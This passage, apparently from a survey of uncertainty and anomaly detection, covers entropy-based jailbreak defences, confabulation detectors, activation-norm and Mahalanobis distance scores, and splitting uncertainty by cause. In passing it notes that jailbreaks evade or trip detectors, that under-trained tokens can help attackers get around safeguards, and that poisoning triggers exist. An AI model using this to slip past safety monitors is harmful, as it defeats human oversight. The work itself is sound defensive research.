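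Harmless answers can also produce a lasting rise, so the researchers describe $C_t$ as a control signal, "not a label of harmfulness". The defence uses it to scale one layer's contribution at recent positions by a factor of $1 - \beta C_t$, with a minimum of −1, rather than to block anything directly. With their setting of $\beta = 9$, the contribution disappears when $C_t$ reaches 0.11 and changes sign above that. The effect on the answer depends on what the layer was contributing. In examples on Llama, the intervention moved activations towards refusal for harmful prompts and away from it for harmless ones.

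They tested the defence on seven families of jailbreak, and on 550 harmless prompts that mention sensitive subjects or use alarming words:

| Model | Attacks blocked, before | Attacks blocked, after | Harmless prompts refused, before | Harmless prompts refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 97% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 98% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30% | 89% | 13.7% | 6.8% |

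The gains were smaller on some other models. On Qwen3 8B, the share of attacks blocked rose only from 67% to 68%. On Qwen3 14B, the defence stopped 15.9% of attack prompts that had previously worked but let through 8.6% that the model had previously blocked. Without the baseline, the defence still blocked 94% of attacks on Llama, but the model refused 78% of the harmless prompts.

In a separate experiment, Dang and colleagues tested $C_t$ as an alarm, without any intervention, on 650 jailbreak prompts and the 550 harmless ones, using the three models in the table. They set thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless training examples. When they treated a high $C_t$ as a sign of danger, they detected almost no attacks. When they learned the direction of the rule from training examples, they detected 77% within 32 steps, with a false alarm rate of 4.4%. Plain attention entropy, also with a learned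 direction, detected 75% at a false alarm rate of 5.1%. Comparing each prompt with its own baseline mainly made detection faster, raising the share of attacks detected by the fourth step from 46% to 65%.

The fixed rule failed, yet the defence uses it to decide how strongly to intervene. The defence's success therefore probably doesn't come from $C_t$ being higher during attacks. More likely, altering this layer affects harmful and harmless answers differently, even when the signal is similar.

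### The same entropies and confabulation

Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, use logit-lens entropy to find false or unsupported answers. They apply the lens to the attention output, the feedforward output and the running total in each layer. This gives 84 to 126 numbers per answer, depending on the model, and a probe learns to combine them. They reason that the parts of the network should converge on the same continuation when the answer is well supported, and that entropy should stay high through more layers when it isn't.

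The tests covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, with 10,000 examples from each set. The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, compared with 0.53 to 0.75 for perplexity on the same examples. The most informative layer varied with the model and the questions. A simpler probe averaged 0.81 with only the running total and 0.88 with all three points. This approach is closer to detectors that use many signals than to a threshold on one number.

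Yang and colleagues fed prepared answers through the models instead of letting them write their own, so the experiment measures something slightly different from a model making up an answer. A model that can answer a question correctly may show uncertainty when it processes a wrong answer, but it might not show the same uncertainty about an error it produced confidently itself.

The attack detector tracks entropy from token to token within one layer, while the confabulation detector compares entropy across layers. The two patterns could be independent, but Nikolenko and colleagues did not test confabulated answers, Yang and colleagues did not test attacks, and no published study appears to have run both detectors on the same inputs. So we don't know how often an honest question that leads to an invented answer would trigger the attack detector, or how the confabulation detector would score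 a truthful answer to a jailbreak. Since both detectors start from logit-lens entropies, a single pass over each prompt and its answer would supply the data for both.

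## Size and distance of activations

A monitor can measure how large activations are, or how far they lie from those of familiar inputs, without first converting them into predictions as the logit lens does. Researchers developed most of these measures for image classifiers, which compute a score for each label on a fixed list and turn the scores into probabilities with softmax. This section starts with the experiments on images because they are larger and better controlled than those on language models.

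### Why familiar images can produce larger activations

A classifier's label scores depend directly on the activation norm. If $f$ is the activation vector just before the last layer, $w_k$ is the vector of weights for label $k$, and $\theta_k$ is the angle between them, the score for that label is

$$z_k = \lVert f \rVert \, \lVert w_k \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* that training increases activation norms, because it rewards the network for giving the correct label a probability close to 1. Suppose the weight vectors have length 1, and a photograph of a cat has a cosine of 0.8 with "cat" and 0.3 with "dog". If the activation norm is 2, the scores are 1.6 and 0.6, and "cat" has a probability of 0.73. If the norm is 10, the scores are 8 and 3, and the probability rises to 0.993.

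Training strengthens the response to features that help recognise the training images. An unfamiliar image with few of those features should produce a weaker response and a smaller norm.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the norm of a network's activations can detect unfamiliar images, using networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, as most researchers in this field do, and measured the *pass rate*, the percentage of new images that were also accepted. A lower pass rate is better, and random guessing would give 95%. With a network called ResNet18, the norm had a pass rate of 7% for house numbers, 31% for textures and 63% for photographs of places. The probability of the top label, a common uncertainty score, had pass rates of 52%, 59% and 61% respectively.

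Yu and colleagues attribute the differences to visual complexity. The house numbers and textures are simpler than the training photographs, while the places are about as complex. A small norm may therefore be partly due to a lack of detail in the picture.

The result also depends on the layer. In the same network, new images had small norms in the second-to-last block of layers but large ones in the last block. To choose a block without using any new images, Yu and colleagues cut training photographs into nine squares, shuffled the squares and looked for the block where the norm fell most. A shuffled photograph resembles nonsense more than novelty, so this procedure relies on both affecting the norm in the same way.

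Novelty and nonsense can have opposite effects on the size, or norm, of activations. Müller and Hein (2025) found this in *Mahalanobis++*, using classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. Natural photographs of things outside those labels often had larger norms than familiar ones, while noise and plain-colour images tended to have smaller norms. Müller and Hein note that the earlier claim that new images have small norms rested mostly on simple networks with very long training.

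### Confident predictions on meaningless images

The formula for the label scores also shows how a network can be confident about an image unlike anything in its training data. If the cosines are only 0.2 and 0.1 but the norm is 50, the scores are 10 and 5. The top label then has a probability of 0.993, the same as for the cat with a norm of 10, even though the activation vector barely points towards either label.

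In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune ran search programs that repeatedly altered an image to raise a network's confidence in some label. Some of the resulting images looked like television static or abstract patterns to people, but the network assigned them labels such as "lion" with a probability above 99%. A large activation norm is one possible cause of this high confidence. Because a program searched for these images, they are closer to optimised-string attacks than to accidental nonsense.

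Li and colleagues found, without any such search, that a standard ImageNet classifier was often very confident about photographs of striped surfaces that belonged to none of its categories. Uncertainty scores distinguished these photographs from familiar images about as well as chance.

### Distance from familiar activations

A distance score takes account of direction as well as size. The usual choice is the *Mahalanobis distance*. If $\mu$ is the average activation vector for familiar inputs and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together, the distance of an input $x$ with activations $f(x)$ is

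$$d(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (f(x)-\mu)}$$

Suppose there are only two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The points $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ both have a norm of 1.41. The second has a larger distance, 3.16 compared with 1.05, because in familiar data the two activations rarely move in opposite directions.

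In a classifier, the activations for each label have a different mean, so the detector computes the distance to every mean and keeps the smallest. It normally uses one covariance matrix for all labels, which assumes that each label's activations form a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape.

Müller and Hein found that many classifiers violate this assumption, mainly because norms vary widely both within and between labels. In the SwinV2 classifier, images with large norms had large distances and images with small norms had small ones, whether or not the images were familiar. Müller and Hein then multiplied the activations of the new images by a constant and left those of the familiar images unchanged. The detector caught every new image when they doubled the activations, but classified every new image as familiar when they halved them. It also classified them all as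 familiar when the constant was zero, which erased all information about the images from the activations.

The remedy that Müller and Hein propose is to divide each activation vector by its norm before computing means, covariances and distances:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x) \rVert}$$

On five sets of new images, this lowered the average pass rate of 44 classifiers from 42.5% to 34.9% and improved 41 of them. For SwinV2 on NINCO, a set checked for familiar objects, the rate fell from 58% to 31%. Two of the three exceptions were trained with a recipe that already produced fairly uniform norms.

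Normalisation also helped detect meaningless images. Müller and Hein used 17 simple tests with noise and plain-colour images, and counted a test as failed if at least 10% of the images passed as familiar. SwinV2 failed ten tests with the ordinary distance and none after normalisation.

But normalisation also makes noise and new species trigger the same kind of alarm. Before normalisation, plain-colour images tended to have small norms and new natural photographs large ones. A monitor that also recorded the norm might use this difference to help tell the two groups apart, although they could still overlap.

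*Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (Cook, Lavoie and Waslander, 2024) also recommends normalising. The authors observe that the norm mostly reflects a classifier's confidence, so a perfect photograph of a cat can look unfamiliar because its norm is unusually large. They trained a second network to estimate how common each normalised activation vector is among familiar images. With a ResNet50 classifier, this method had an AUROC of 0.98 for textures but only 0.72 to 0.82 for three sets of natural photographs, where simpler scores did better. A detector's result on textures is therefore weak evidence of how well it will recognise a new plant as unfamiliar.

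### Uncertain, distant or new

An uncertainty score measures how hard it is to choose among the known labels, and a distance score measures how unusual the activations are. Li and colleagues argue that neither measures novelty, which is whether the input comes from a different source than the training data. A classifier trained only to tell cats from trucks doesn't need to learn the features that would distinguish the two sources.

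Li and colleagues first tested uncertainty on familiar images with several valid labels, such as a photograph that shows two different objects. The uncertainty scores were high, as they should be for such images. But the scores separated these images from images of new categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6, so uncertainty was a poor guide to whether an image was new or just had more than one correct label.

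Next, they measured pass rates for 14 classifiers on three sets of new images. When the score was the probability of the top label, 66.5% of new images passed on average. The average pass rate was also over 60% for each of three other uncertainty scores, including entropy. On the set that most resembled ImageNet, the pass rate was 77% for a standard ResNet-50 and still 56% for the largest model, which had been pretrained on a vast collection of internet images.

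The same problem appeared with text. Li and colleagues used BART, a language model, further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right 96% of the time on familiar kinds of text. When they gave it sentence pairs from image captions, 95% to 96% passed as familiar, about the same as with random guessing. For pairs made from questions and Wikipedia passages, the rate was 83% to 88%. Passing the captions may be harmless, since they pose the same task as the training data and the model may judge many of them correctly, but the scores still failed to show that the text was new.

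Distance can miss a new class whose activations resemble those of a familiar one. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The activations for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54.

To find out how much information about novelty the activations contained, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of familiar and new images, although a real detector would not have the new images in advance. Even this classifier made errors on the hardest set, and with the largest model it fell about 5% short of the possible AUROC. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, and a more flexible one might find further differences.

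Most of the room for improvement lay in the choice of directions in activation space. Keeping only those that best separated a given set of new images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set made detection of the others worse, so a designer who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect can't choose them. Detection also improved steadily as Li and colleagues gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike, even though that matrix describes the familiar data less well.

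One of several popular remedies tested was a hybrid score that added the Mahalanobis distance to the uncertainty of the top label. It improved detection of textures for some classifiers but had no clear advantage on the other two sets, and it cannot separate images with the same activations.

Adding an "other" label worked only for things that resembled the training examples of "other". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly labelled bottles and cans "other" but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

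Another remedy, *outlier exposure*, trains the network to be uncertain about a large collection of outside images. This improved detection of most new categories, though not of handwritten digits, but reduced accuracy on altered or differently sourced pictures of familiar things by more than 10%. Many users would prefer the network to handle such pictures correctly instead of flagging them.

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that a score may be useful without measuring novelty itself, provided that new inputs usually score higher than familiar ones. With normalised distances, the best of Müller and Hein's 44 classifiers had an average pass rate of 18%, and none of the new images had been used to build the detector. Müller and Hein note that most of the test sets contain some images of familiar objects, so some of the supposed misses may be correct. Li and colleagues concede that training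 on many categories generally improves detection.

This reply is convincing for some deployments, but the benchmarks may overstate how well the scores detect novelty. NINCO contains no familiar objects, and the average pass rate there was still 43% after normalisation. Li and colleagues also found that detection improved sharply when a network's earlier training had included images similar to the "new" ones. Such images are not unfamiliar to the network, even though its list of labels doesn't cover them. Detection doesn't have this advantage when a language model is asked about an event that happened after its training.

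Even so, pass rates of 60% to 70% are well below the 95% expected from guessing, so uncertainty scores contain some information about novelty.

### Under-trained tokens

In language models, a small vector does identify one narrow problem, namely tokens that rarely or never appear in the training text, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". These tokens can arise because developers often build a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, from different text than they use to train the model. They can lead to garbled or invented output, and attackers may be able to use them to get around safeguards.

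*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) looks for such tokens in the table that converts each input token into a vector of numbers. Training updates a token's vector when the token appears in the text. Many training procedures also shrink all the weights slightly at every step (*weight decay*). If a token never appears, its vector only shrinks. At 0.01% per step, for example, less than 1/20,000 of the vector's original length would remain after 100,000 steps.

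They checked this with OLMo, an open model whose developers supplied each token's count in the training data. The norm was closely related to this count, from tokens that never appeared to very common ones. They also asked the model to repeat tokens and marked a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. Testing 49,575 tokens this way found 191 under-trained ones, and testing only the 993 most suspicious found 175. Across the models they examined, under-trained tokens typically made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

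The small norm is informative because, with suitable weight decay, it mainly results from a lack of training examples. Without weight decay, token vectors may stay near their starting size. Some models also use the same table for input and output. For those models, Land and Bartolo had to measure how close each token's vector is to the vectors of tokens known to be unused.

This norm depends on the model's weights rather than its activations, so it is the same for every prompt and a developer can compute it once. The developer can use it to find a gap in training, but not to tell why a token appears in a particular prompt. An attacker may have put the token there, or it may come from an ordinary document. One of the under-trained tokens in Llama 2 was "Mediabestanden", Dutch for "media files".

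### Activation norms in language models

Evidence about the norms of language-model activations is limited. A few studies report norms or distances for only one condition, but none of those described below compares attacks, nonsense and confabulations in the same model.

Where the norm is measured matters in these models too. *EigenTrack* (2025) notes that language models rescale their activations in every layer, so a norm taken just after this step varies little. The norm of the running total before rescaling can vary much more.

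Language models usually give the first token of a text an exceptionally large activation vector, which attracts much of the attention in later layers. The clearest measurement comes from Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), who found in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* that when a prompt to Llama 2 repeats one word many times, the norm of that word's activation vector rises until it is similar to the first token's.

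This happens because attention takes a weighted average of earlier tokens. After hundreds of copies of "poem", the first attention layer's output is almost the same as for a single "poem" at the start of a text. A few neurons that normally increase the norm of the first token's activation therefore do the same for the latest copy. When Yona and colleagues switched off these neurons, the norms fell sharply for both.

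Repeated words raise the norm, even though they should lower perplexity. Plain-colour images, by contrast, usually have small norms. The mechanism depends on repetition, so it doesn't predict how random characters or a badly decoded file would score. The first token of every ordinary prompt also has a very large norm, so a monitor that recorded only the largest norm in a prompt could miss the repetition. It would have a better chance of detecting it if it ignored the first token.

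Some attacks raise norms as well. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) reports that each of seven attack triggers raised norms in ten layers, which were selected because their norms tracked the model's performance most closely. The model's design differs from Llama 2's, so the sizes of the two effects aren't comparable, but a high norm alone could come from either an attack or endless repetition.

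To detect made-up answers, Singh and Paudel (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, have a small model read another model's text. The small model's activation norms are one of eighteen kinds of feature their detector uses, alongside entropy, attention and other measurements, so the detector's overall accuracy doesn't show how much the norms contribute.

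Distance scores for language models can also fail to distinguish the conditions. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a safety filter that computes the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe one. The filter flags the prompt as out-of-distribution if both distances exceed a threshold. A new type of jailbreak could be flagged, but so could a harmless question on an unusual subject. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) found that jailbreaks were about twice as far from normal queries as normal queries were from one another. This is evidence that distance can help detect jailbreaks, but not that it can distinguish them from other unusual inputs.

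*EigenTrack* hypothesizes that activations lose structure and become more like random noise both when a model makes things up and when it writes text unlike its training data. If so, measuring that loss would help detect either condition but could not by itself show which one had occurred.

A related measure ignores size altogether. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, calculate how much of a vector's squared length comes from its largest entries. If $T$ contains the largest 10% of the entries of the last activation vector $h$, the share is

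$$S = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} h_i^2}{\sum_{i} h_i^2}$$

The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same norm, but the largest entry accounts for 64% of the squared length in the first and 100% in the second. Doubling a vector does not change this share.

Jin and colleagues found that activations became more concentrated as mathematics problems got harder. The trend was clear across a dataset but noisy for single inputs. They report p-values below $10^{-119}$ on 10,000 problems, but with a sample that large, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce such values, and it would account for only about 5% of the variation between problems.

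Concentration also rose when multiple-choice questions had more wrong options, when the model had to process longer text, and when a supplied passage contradicted what the model had learned. An alarm based on concentration might detect a contradictory passage planted by an attacker, but a long contract or a hard but legitimate mathematics problem could also set it off.

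## Splitting uncertainty by its cause

A high uncertainty score doesn't show why a model is uncertain, so many researchers want to replace it with two scores. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and no amount of training removes it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction, and it links the growing interest in the distinction to safety requirements.

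The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what a model can observe. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, whose uncertainty most people would call aleatoric. Someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance, so for that person some of the uncertainty would be epistemic.

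### The formula

The usual formula needs several predictions for the same input. Researchers get them by training several networks on the same task (an *ensemble*), or by running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. If member $i$ of $N$ predicts the probabilities $p_i$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average prediction, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

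The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The epistemic part $I$ is the *mutual information* between the prediction and the choice of member, which measures how much the members disagree. It equals the total minus the aleatoric part.

Suppose three ensembles of four members answer a yes-or-no question:

| Members' probabilities of "yes" | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
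|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

A monitor that used only the average prediction could not tell these ensembles apart. In the top row, every member gives the two answers equal probability. In the middle row, every member gives one answer a probability of 100%, but they disagree on which, so two of them must be wrong.

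However, the formula can count ignorance as randomness. If four members have no information about a question and so all output 0.5, the formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of zero. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the related criticism that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance. For example, an ensemble whose members are spread evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1 has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.19, far below the 0.69 in the middle row.

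### The noisy TV problem

Research on curiosity shows why the distinction matters for telling nonsense from novelty. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Designers can encourage it to explore by giving it an extra reward when its model of the world predicts badly. This extra reward is high in unfamiliar places and should fall as the model learns.

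In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber pointed out that an agent that seeks out prediction errors will concentrate on whatever is "inherently unpredictable", because its predictions there will always be wrong. His *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes an agent in front of a screen of white noise, and the opposite case of an agent that stays in the dark and always sees the same thing. For a language model, the equivalents are a page of random characters and a page that repeats one word.

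The thought experiment became known as the noisy TV problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) turned it into an experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They placed an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the reward consistently.

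Even a perfect predictive model would not solve the problem, because the curiosity reward was based on surprisal, and the expected surprisal of a random event under such a model equals its entropy. If the television had 50 equally likely channels, the agent would receive an average reward of 3.9 per switch forever, while a new but predictable room would give no reward once the model had learned it. Burda and colleagues added the television to the maze because they had not seen this effect in their experiments on games.

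Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Reward improvement.** Schmidhuber rewarded the agent when its predictions got better. In a partly random world with 100 states, the model's error on the predictable parts fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.
- **Ignore what the agent can't influence.** *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) uses the example of leaves in a breeze, whose exact movements are unpredictable but don't matter to the agent. Its remedy is to predict only features that affect the agent or that it can affect. A television with a remote control defeats this, and the one in the maze was of this kind.
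- **Predict something that isn't random.** In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), one network learns to predict the output of another, fixed network for the current observation. The right answer never changes for a given picture, but a screen that kept showing new patterns could still produce errors.
- **Estimate the noise.** *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) uses an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty to avoid the trap.

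*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compared the original reward with Schmidhuber's remedy, which rewards the agent for improvement, on a grid where half the cells showed random patterns. After 35,000 steps, the model's average error on the learnable cells was 7.1 with the original reward and 2.9 with the remedy. The unavoidable error on the random cells was also about 7.1, so the model trained with the original reward predicted the learnable cells about as badly as the best possible model would predict the random ones.

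A perplexity filter has the same weakness as the original reward. Random characters and Faroese text can both have high surprisal, but only the Faroese would become easier to predict with training. In principle, a monitor could separate them by training a copy of the model on similar text and checking whether its predictions improved. This would take more text of the same kind and much more computation than calculating a single score.

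An ensemble with fixed weights may not separate random characters from Faroese, because nonsense can also be unfamiliar and cause epistemic uncertainty. Networks not trained on random characters have not learned that the next character is unpredictable, so their predictions may differ as much as they do on Faroese. Their uncertainty becomes purely aleatoric only when they have been trained on enough random text to spread their probability in the same way.

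### Tests of the split

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether the formula gives two different measurements in practice by applying it to twelve methods that produce several predictions per image. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99, so an image that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. On the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, eleven of the twelve methods had correlations of at least 0.93.

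Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. They used disagreement among human labellers as an imperfect measure of true ambiguity. Almost all the uncertainty scores they tested had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with this disagreement, so the unavoidable correlation could be larger than they estimate.

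de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reject correlation as a test altogether. If unclear images are also unfamiliar ones, two accurate estimates should rise together. Their own test changes one cause at a time. They shuffled the labels of a growing share of the training images, which adds noise, and separately varied the amount of training data, which changes what the network can know. Each estimate should follow the errors due to its own cause and ignore those due to the other.

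An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet gave these correlations between each estimate and the error rate, ignoring their sign:

| Estimate | When label noise varied | When the amount of data varied |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.999 | 0.947 |
| Epistemic | 0.015 | 0.974 |

The epistemic estimate passed, but the aleatoric one failed because it also changed with the amount of data. De Jong and colleagues caution that these results are for whole datasets and may not hold for single inputs, which a monitor has to assess.

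The epistemic estimate also failed when the networks were pretrained. De Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three networks from the same ImageNet weights on CIFAR-10. The correlation between the epistemic estimate and errors from label noise was 0.985, compared with 0.312 for networks trained from scratch. The pretrained networks hardly disagreed with one another, perhaps because they started from the same weights. Language models may have the same problem, since a developer who wants an ensemble would usually fine-tune copies of one pretrained model.

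Part of the problem is the formula itself. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of the two values. If five members are each certain about a yes-or-no question, they can only vote 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so their epistemic uncertainty must be 0, 0.50 or 0.67.

When all the members are nearly certain of the same answer, the aleatoric part must be larger than the epistemic part. For example, if four members give "yes" a probability of 1 and the fifth gives it 0.9, the aleatoric part is 0.065 and the epistemic part is 0.033. Larger networks tend to be more confident, so more of their predictions fall in this range. In experiments by Christensen and colleagues, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% in the largest networks, though they don't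 consider this limit the only cause. Adding members to the ensemble raised the share.

Newer papers report better separation, but some of their methods depend on extra information. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that its epistemic estimate follows prediction errors and its aleatoric estimate follows disagreement between human labellers. The aleatoric result held only for datasets that record such disagreement. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), which studies facial expressions, notes that both estimates rise when images are corrupted. It therefore checks the aleatoric estimate against human disagreement and the epistemic estimate against changes in the source of the images.

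### Separate scores for separate outliers

An alternative is to start with two scores that measure different things. Mucsányi and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance was the best score for detecting corrupted images but did not correlate with human disagreement. Its correlation with an ordinary classifier's uncertainty was only 0.15. However, they had tuned the distance score on the same corruptions, and its lead disappeared when the corruptions were stronger.

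Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Are All Outliers Alike?*, show why such scores can complement each other. They trained a classifier on points that form two half-moons, one for each label, and added three clusters of outliers. Cluster A lies far from all the training data. Cluster B lies away from each half-moon but within the overall spread of the data. Cluster C lies near the boundary between the labels. Clusters A and B represent epistemic uncertainty, and C represents aleatoric uncertainty. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar points, four scores gave these results:

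| Score | Outliers detected | Clusters it failed to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance from all training data | 39% | B and C |
| Probability of the top label | 61% | A |
| Poor fit to the main directions of variation within each label | 81% | C |
| Disagreement among the labels of nearby training points | 15% | A and B |

Together, the four scores detected 99.6% of the outliers. Kaur and colleagues used a similar combination on real images, and it usually did better than Mahalanobis distance alone. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the combination detected 86% of house numbers, compared with 73% for distance alone. Distance alone did better for a network trained on house numbers.

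The image detector combined its four scores into a weighted sum, which doesn't show which kind of outlier it found. In the half-moon example, a high distance with a confident label would point to cluster A, and a low distance with an uncertain label would point to C. A monitor could use this pattern only if it kept the scores separate.

### Knowable and unknowable tokens

The next word of a text is often uncertain even to someone who knows the subject. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Vänern, a lake in Sweden. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so uncertainty about it is epistemic. "Vänern is" has many, so much of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

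Nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a substitute. They selected tokens that a small model was uncertain about. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the larger model was confident about the token, and aleatoric if the larger model was uncertain too. They then trained a probe to predict this label from the small model's activations alone.

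When a small model is uncertain about a token, a large one often is too, so the researchers had to keep the probe from relying only on the small model's entropy. They used only tokens for which that entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, roughly a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens. They also balanced the labels and the preceding tokens.

With Llama 7B as the small model and Llama 65B as the large one, the probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on new Wikipedia articles, while a threshold on the small model's entropy had 0.54. The same probe reached 0.79 on computer code, 0.81 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums. The activations therefore contain information about the cause of uncertainty that the entropy lacks. This test left out cases where the large model's entropy was low but not close to zero, and including them lowered accuracy from about 85% to 75%.

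Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no larger model. They showed the small model a prompt with one of its own suggested continuations, then repeated the prompt. They expected the model to copy the suggestion when it lacked knowledge, and to keep its probabilities spread out when many continuations were reasonable. The method achieved AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71 for Llama 7B, but only 0.53 to 0.54 for Pythia, another family of open models.

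The labels can be wrong for novel events. If neither model knows about a recent event, both are uncertain, so the method labels the uncertainty aleatoric even though a news report would remove it. The tests also used only cases where the small model was uncertain, so they don't show whether the probe could detect a confident error.

### Ambiguity, ignorance and variety

Even a perfect two-way split would be too coarse for many questions. An ambiguous question and a request with many right answers both cause aleatoric uncertainty, but a system should ask for clarification of the first and answer the second.

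*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) targets ambiguity by varying the question instead of the model. It generates several clarified versions of a question and measures how much the answers differ between them. For example, a model asked when "the war" ended might answer 1918 or 1945. If it always gives the right year once the question names the war, all of the entropy comes from disagreement between versions. In an ensemble of models, that disagreement would count as epistemic under the formula, but here it counts as aleatoric because the question varies while the model stays the same.

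Goloburda and colleagues built a dataset to compare three causes of uncertainty directly. They started from questions with several correct answers and had GPT-5 write three versions of each, then had people check and correct them. The first version had a single answer, so errors reflected missing knowledge. The second accepted any of several answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third left out essential information, as in "When was that building constructed?" The dataset contains 539 sets of three questions.

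Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B answered 65% to 69% of the single-answer questions correctly and 71% to 77% of those with several answers. They asked for clarification on only 3.5%, 0% and 0.7% of the ambiguous questions. Goloburda and colleagues describe these answers as uninstructed, but their prompt asked for one short sentence containing only the answer, which probably discouraged the models from asking for clarification.

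The researchers then tested twenty uncertainty scores by discarding the most uncertain answers first and measuring how much the quality of the rest improved. A result of 1 matches a perfect ranking, and 0 is no better than discarding at random. The "ambiguous" column includes both ambiguous and single-answer questions, and any direct answer to an ambiguous question counts as wrong. "Stated confidence" is the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct.

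| Model | Score | Single answer | Several answers | Ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| | Average token entropy | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Gemma | Semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| | Average token entropy | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
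| Qwen | Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| | Average token entropy | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| | Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

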